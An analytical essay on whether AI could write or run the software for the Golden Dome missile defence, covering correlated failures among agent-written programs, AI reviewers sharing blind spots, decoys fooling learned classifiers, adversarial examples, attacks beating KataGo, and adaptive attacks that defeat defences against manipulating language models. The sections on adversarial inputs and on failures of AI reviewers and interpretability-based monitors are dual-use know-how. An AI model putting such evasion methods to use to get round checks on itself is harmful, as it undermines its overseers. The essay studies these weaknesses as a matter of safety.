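In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program that applied 15 conditions to radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Once each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared their results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

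Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would have produced about 127 tests on which two or more programs failed. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Programs from different universities also shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined.

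As Littlewood and Strigini describe, programs can fail together even if their programmers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. For example, if 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else, then each program fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million inputs, but they actually do so once in 10,000.

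Some supporters of the technique attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had tested one problem with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They had originally concluded that multiple versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, but did not claim they were useless. They advised against relying on the technique where lives were at stake until there was more evidence.

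Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of those, 27 made no mistakes in a million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. One very faulty program accounts for most of the 115. Without it, about 31 joint failures would be expected, and there would still have been at least 419.

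Many of these failures came from the same error in geometry. The program had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions used the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

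Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 tests on average, and a group of three failed 131. The worst program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst group failed 419. Voting removed most mistakes that only one program made, but it could not remove a mistake that two of the three shared.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found smaller benefits with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24 per cent of the possible gain. Asking a model to be unconventional made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest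 ones a problem allowed, and a missile attack would consist largely of such inputs.

It is unclear whether better models will make these shared errors less common. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in ways less similar to those of other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the opposite with over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance, and more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. Both groups tested models that are now old, and choosing an answer is a different task from writing a program.

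### One AI checking another

A project that let agents write its code would probably have other agents review it. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of mistakes independently, only 4 per cent will get past both. If they have the same blind spots, 20 per cent will still get through. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family are likely to share blind spots because they have similar training. Without a separate specification, the reviewer can only check the code against itself.

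There is some direct evidence of this. *Coding Triangle* (2025) reports that when the model DeepSeek-V3 judged its own solutions and those of another model, QWQ-32B, it was more inclined to accept its own as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. But a second review by the same model can still find new problems. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured an overlap of only 52.2 per cent between the problems that the same model found in different reviews.

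Recent tests of AI reviewers have produced sharply different results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models review 2,180 programs, half of them correct and half wrong. Seven of the models, including four versions of Claude, accepted between 77 and 95 per cent of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected between 41 and 58 per cent of the correct ones. No model told the correct program from the wrong one in more than 19 per cent of matched pairs.

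*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports much better results for hardware designs, which engineers write in a kind of code. Of 12 current models, 11 missed at most 3.5 per cent of the faulty designs. The models rejected between 2 and 59 per cent of the correct ones, but a missile defence project could tolerate many false alarms during development if its reviewers caught nearly every fault.

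The difference may be partly due to the kind of mistake. A reviewer can often find a faulty calculation by working through the code, but a program built on a false assumption may be internally consistent. If a specification wrongly states that Soviet decoys never jolt the bus, a reviewing agent that relies on it will approve code that counts a warhead for every jolt. To reject that code, the reviewer would need information the writer did not have, such as measurements of a real Soviet decoy.

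## Whether an AI system could be trusted to run the battle

People have months or years to find mistakes in software that AI writes in peacetime, but an AI system running the battle would have seconds to decide which objects were warheads and which to shoot at. Gozzo's interviewees expected expert systems to do this. A designer today would more likely choose a system that learns from data, and some of Parnas's objections do not apply to that kind of system.

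### Learning from examples instead of experts

The builders of an expert system write its rules. The builders of a learned system write a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training program sets the weights from examples. A neural network is a formula of this kind with many layers and often millions or billions of weights, but a single weight is enough to show how training works. Suppose that *x* is the size of the jolt when a bus releases an object, and that the system estimates the probability that the object is a warhead as

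*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*wx*)).

The weight *w* starts at zero, so *p* is 0.5 for every object. The training program takes an example with a known answer, *y* = 1 for a warhead or *y* = 0 for a decoy, and adjusts the weight:

new *w* = *w* + 0.5 × (*y* − *p*) × *x*.

If the first example is a warhead with a jolt of 2, the weight becomes 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.5, and the system's estimate for the same jolt rises to 0.73. After thousands of examples, the weights of a large network can capture combinations of faint clues that no specialist would have thought to write down.

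Parnas had asked whom an expert system for missile defence could copy, since perhaps nobody could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. A system that learns from data can do without such an expert if it has examples already known to be warheads or decoys, which could come from test flights, intelligence or simulation. Its accuracy therefore depends on how closely those examples resemble the attack.

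Work on a similar problem in the 1980s showed how much this matters. Gorman and Sejnowski (1988), in *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*, trained small neural networks to tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder from that of a similarly shaped rock. They had 208 echoes, recorded from many angles. When they divided the echoes at random, training on 192 and testing on the other 16, their best network classified 84.7 per cent of the test echoes correctly. Some divisions gave poor results, probably because the training echoes included too few from certain angles. When they made sure both sets covered every angle, accuracy rose to 90.4 per cent, even though they trained on only 104 echoes.

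The designers of a missile defence could not match their examples to the test in this way, because the enemy would decide what the battle contained. Suppose that one object in ten is a warhead, and that in the training data 90 per cent of warheads and 1 per cent of decoys produce a strong jolt. The probability that an object with a strong jolt is a warhead is then

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91,

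and a well-trained system will report about 91 per cent. Now suppose that the enemy imitates the jolt with a thruster, so that 90 per cent of decoys produce a strong one too. The true probability falls to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.10,

but the system will still report 91 per cent until somebody retrains it.

A system can also learn by fighting simulated battles, trying different ways to assign interceptors and favouring those that save more targets. Go programs became much stronger than any person by playing against themselves. This method suits assigning interceptors better than telling decoys from warheads. Engineers know how far and how fast their own interceptors fly, so they can simulate them accurately, but they have to guess what the enemy's decoys look like.

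### Plans, tests and working systems in Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the missile defence that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, revives the idea of interceptors in orbit and would also defend against hypersonic and cruise missiles. The Pentagon wants a first working version by the summer of 2028 and the complete system in 2035. In April 2026 Golden Dome's director, General Michael Guetlein, warned a Senate subcommittee that adversaries were adding decoys and other penetration aids to their missiles. His written testimony, *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026), describes a coalition of companies building the command and control system but does not mention AI.

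Other officials have said more about AI, mostly when describing plans. Slides from a closed meeting with industry in August 2025 included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025). Officials did not explain what this would mean in practice. One attendee gave the familiar argument about speed, and added that a defence against Russia or China might face hundreds of missiles instead of a handful.

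Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile and space programmes, described a more specific plan in Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). The Army would define what operators do at their terminals, identify the data behind each decision, write down the criteria, and program AI to make the same decisions. At certain points the software would have to return the decision to a person. This is close to how people built expert systems in the 1980s, so Parnas's question about whom to copy applies again. Air defence crews have shot down aircraft and shorter-range missiles, but nobody has ever fought off a large nuclear attack.

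The clearest public requirements come from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals that closed on 24 September 2026, said that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". It asked for AI that would combine radar, video, satellite images and intelligence reports, and pass the results both to people and to automated command and control. The software would have to deliver them within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It would normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, but would have to cope with bursts of about 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times the data it would normally receive in a minute.

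DIU also required confidence scores, "transparent reasoning" and records of where the data came from. These would help an engineer find out why the software had misclassified an object. They would give little protection against the thruster, because the system could accurately report that it had relied on a strong jolt and was 91 per cent confident. Vendors had to document their models and their training and test data so that the government could evaluate them. But DIU did not require the ability to validate a model against representative operational test cases, and instead listed it among the features that would set a proposal apart.

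Better sensors might do more than better software to separate decoys from warheads. In February 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit asked industry for sensors that could tell them apart and planned to demonstrate some in orbit within two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*.

Tests of Golden Dome have focused on connecting its parts. In January 2026 Guetlein described the command and control system as a "glue layer" joining many existing systems, and said he wanted it by that summer (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*). The first two large tests followed, one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) quotes the programme's vice director, Lieutenant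 General Brian Gibson, saying the tests were meant to validate software and the links between sensors and weapons, but he did not mention any AI function.

In November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that the command and control system had "passed with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that details of the tests are hard to find. Without knowing how many targets and decoys the tests included, outsiders cannot tell whether the software faced any difficult decisions. A test in which every sensor's data reaches the right launcher would be a success for the glue layer but provide no evidence about whether AI can tell decoys from targets.

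Much less has been published about AI already in service. Defense One reports that some parts of missile defence, such as target warning, already have AI elements, but does not describe them. The Space Review gives a fuller account of Maven, a system the Pentagon began in 2017 to identify objects in images. Maven can now track targets and recommend weapons to use against them, and has cut the time between detecting a target and shooting at it from hours to minutes. That would still be too slow for the boost phase, when a missile may burn for only two or three minutes.

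New contracts still focus on sharing data. DefenseScoop's *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort* (2026) reports that Anduril, DRS Raft and Snowflake will build prototypes to connect the Space Force's ground systems. Snowflake promises AI analysis that would give different missions a common picture. The project belongs to a Space Force portfolio for battle management and communications, and DefenseScoop does not describe it as part of Golden Dome.

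In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026), Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, criticise this order of priorities. They searched the programme's awards for the rule that would connect a sensor to a weapon, a model for rehearsing that rule, or a test to prove it, and found none. In their view, the government has bought sensors and is buying interceptors, but has not yet bought the decision-making part. Some contracts are secret, so their search may have missed relevant work. The Eastport Study Group made a similar complaint about SDI's contractors in 1985.

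In *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a panel of the American Physical Society studied defences against a small number of fairly simple North Korean missiles, and considered the problem of midcourse decoys unresolved even for these. A neural network cannot learn to tell a warhead from a decoy if the sensors cannot measure any difference between them.

### When the machine takes over

People in the programme disagree about how much a human should do. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) describes AI as a tool that supports human decisions. Dan Wald, who directs AI work at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, told a 2025 symposium that AI could recommend intercepts while people moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop", supervising instead of making each decision. He thought two people might then do work that now takes a dozen. *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle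 management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025) reports the view of Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon research official, that the system must decide without any human input.

Gopalaswamy and Dant quote Guetlein saying in September 2026 that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerates. This is a sensible protection against accidents, because an alarm is most likely to be false when nobody expects an attack. But years of peacetime operation would show how well people and software work together, and provide very little evidence about the software working alone. The system's makers would therefore have the least evidence about how it performs in a fast-moving attack, when it would be given the most freedom.

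A surprise attack would also begin while the system was still set for peacetime. If a missile burns for 150 seconds and commanders take 60 seconds to agree that the threat has accelerated, 40 per cent of the boost phase has passed before the automatic system can fire. Letting software change the setting would save that time, but the software would then have to judge whether a war had started. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who would make this decision, and what would happen if an adversary learned how to trigger the change.

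One proposal is to write the rules in advance and practise them, as Israel does with its public warnings. An Israeli radar detection can set off an alert within seconds without a person's approval, under rules that the authorities have tested against thousands of real launches. An unnecessary interceptor launch would be more serious than an unnecessary alert, which sends people to shelters, because it could look like an attack on another country's satellites or rockets. The United States also has no comparable record of launches against its own territory with which to test its rules.

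Keeping a person in charge does not ensure a good decision either. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, it arrived while a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. The case for AI would be stronger if an AI system made fewer such mistakes than people under the same conditions. Engineers can measure this much more easily for drones, which attack often, than for intercontinental missiles.

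### Whether engineers can understand a trained network

Parnas distrusted rule-based programs because their makers could not predict what they would do. A neural network might seem even harder to trust, since it contains millions of unlabelled weights instead of readable rules. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those weights do.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. The team is turning to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools, although the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Nobody could read such text for thousands of objects during an attack, but engineers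 might use it beforehand to discover that a network was relying almost entirely on the jolt.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic about the individual parts of a network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. A neuron is a unit that combines several inputs into one output. If a network for sorting decoys were similar, engineers might find one neuron that responded to the jolt and another to an object slowing down in dust.

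Both findings can be true. A person could read every rule in an expert system, but Parnas's complaint was about how hundreds of them acted together. Engineers with understandable neurons would be in about the same position. They could check that each neuron did something sensible, but would still have to find out how the neurons combined when an object produced a strong jolt and also slowed down in dust.

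A network for sorting decoys could also be far smaller than a language model, and mathematicians can prove some things about small networks without explaining how they work. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved safety properties of networks designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 neurons. Engineers could similarly try to prove that a network will still recognise a particular recorded warhead if each sensor reading changes by up to 2 per cent. Such a proof would rule out many unexpected errors near the recorded examples, but it would not cover a new decoy whose readings differed by 30 per cent.

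### Right once and right every time

A battle manager would have to classify the same object repeatedly as new readings arrived. It might reclassify a warhead as a decoy while an interceptor was on its way there, and redirect the interceptor to another target. Accuracy on single answers does not measure how often this would happen.

Current general-purpose models are less consistent than their best scores suggest. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, basing them on questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

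These figures do not give an error rate for missile defence. The exam tested general-purpose models on questions chosen because they had caused trouble, whereas a missile defence would probably use specialised networks trained on radar and infrared data. Engineers can also make a network give the same answer whenever it receives exactly the same input, which removes one source of inconsistency. But an enemy would try to fool the system, which nobody did to the models during the exam.

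The difference between a question and its close variant is more relevant, because no two warheads produce exactly the same readings. Engineers can reduce random mistakes by combining several readings of each object. But this won't help if a decoy imitates a warhead well enough to fool the system on every reading, just as a vote among separately written programs won't correct a mistake they all share.

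### Inputs designed to deceive

Besides imitating the clues that people know about, an enemy can design inputs to make a learned system fail. Researchers call these inputs adversarial examples. The simplest ones exploit the way a neural network adds up many small pieces of evidence.

Suppose that a classifier takes 400 readings of an object's infrared signature, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, and adds the results. A positive total means a warhead, and a particular warhead scores 1.5. Random noise that moves each reading up or down by 0.1 typically changes the total by only about 0.1, because most of the changes cancel out. An enemy who knows the weights can instead move every reading in the direction that lowers the score. The changes then add up to

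400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2,

and the score falls to −0.5, so the classifier mistakes the warhead for a decoy. Each reading has changed no more than it would from noise, but random tests would almost never produce this combination.

Researchers have demonstrated the same effect with physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues printed a model turtle with a surface pattern calculated to make an image classifier misidentify it. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints, though a person would easily have recognised it as a turtle.

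Training on such inputs helps, but has not solved the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used a standard set of small pictures that the best classifiers almost always label correctly. When an attacker could slightly change each picture, the paper's most resistant classifier got about 74 per cent right, while people would have managed about 90 per cent.

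Defences also tend to look better before anyone tries to get around them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. In the originally reported tests of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Guetlein's programme would face the same difficulty if it tested its software only against decoys designed before the software existed.

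Go is a useful comparison because its rules are fixed and a program can practise in exactly the conditions it will face. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a program much stronger than any human player. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although it played badly enough to lose to amateurs. In one method, it let KataGo surround it with a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to defend. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three ways of strengthening such programs, but newly trained opponents defeated all three.

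KataGo was trained in a perfect simulator, yet millions of games against itself did not expose one of its weaknesses. A missile defence would have to be trained in an imperfect simulator. Its designers could train simulated attackers against it, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo, and correct the weaknesses those attackers found, but the experience with Go suggests that a new attacker might find others.

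The enemy would have a harder job than the KataGo researchers in some respects. Wang and colleagues could play KataGo as often as they liked, while a foreign government could not fire missiles at Golden Dome to see which ones it missed. The enemy also could not alter a warhead's infrared signature as precisely as a programmer can alter a picture. The defence could also measure properties that are hard to fake without giving something up. For example, a decoy as heavy as a warhead will recoil like one, but it uses weight that the missile could have used for another warhead.

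These advantages depend partly on secrecy. Guetlein said that hackers began attacking the American defence industry two days after the Senate confirmed him in July 2025. An enemy that stole a copy of the trained network could test decoy designs against it millions of times on its own computers, without launching a missile or revealing which weakness it had found.
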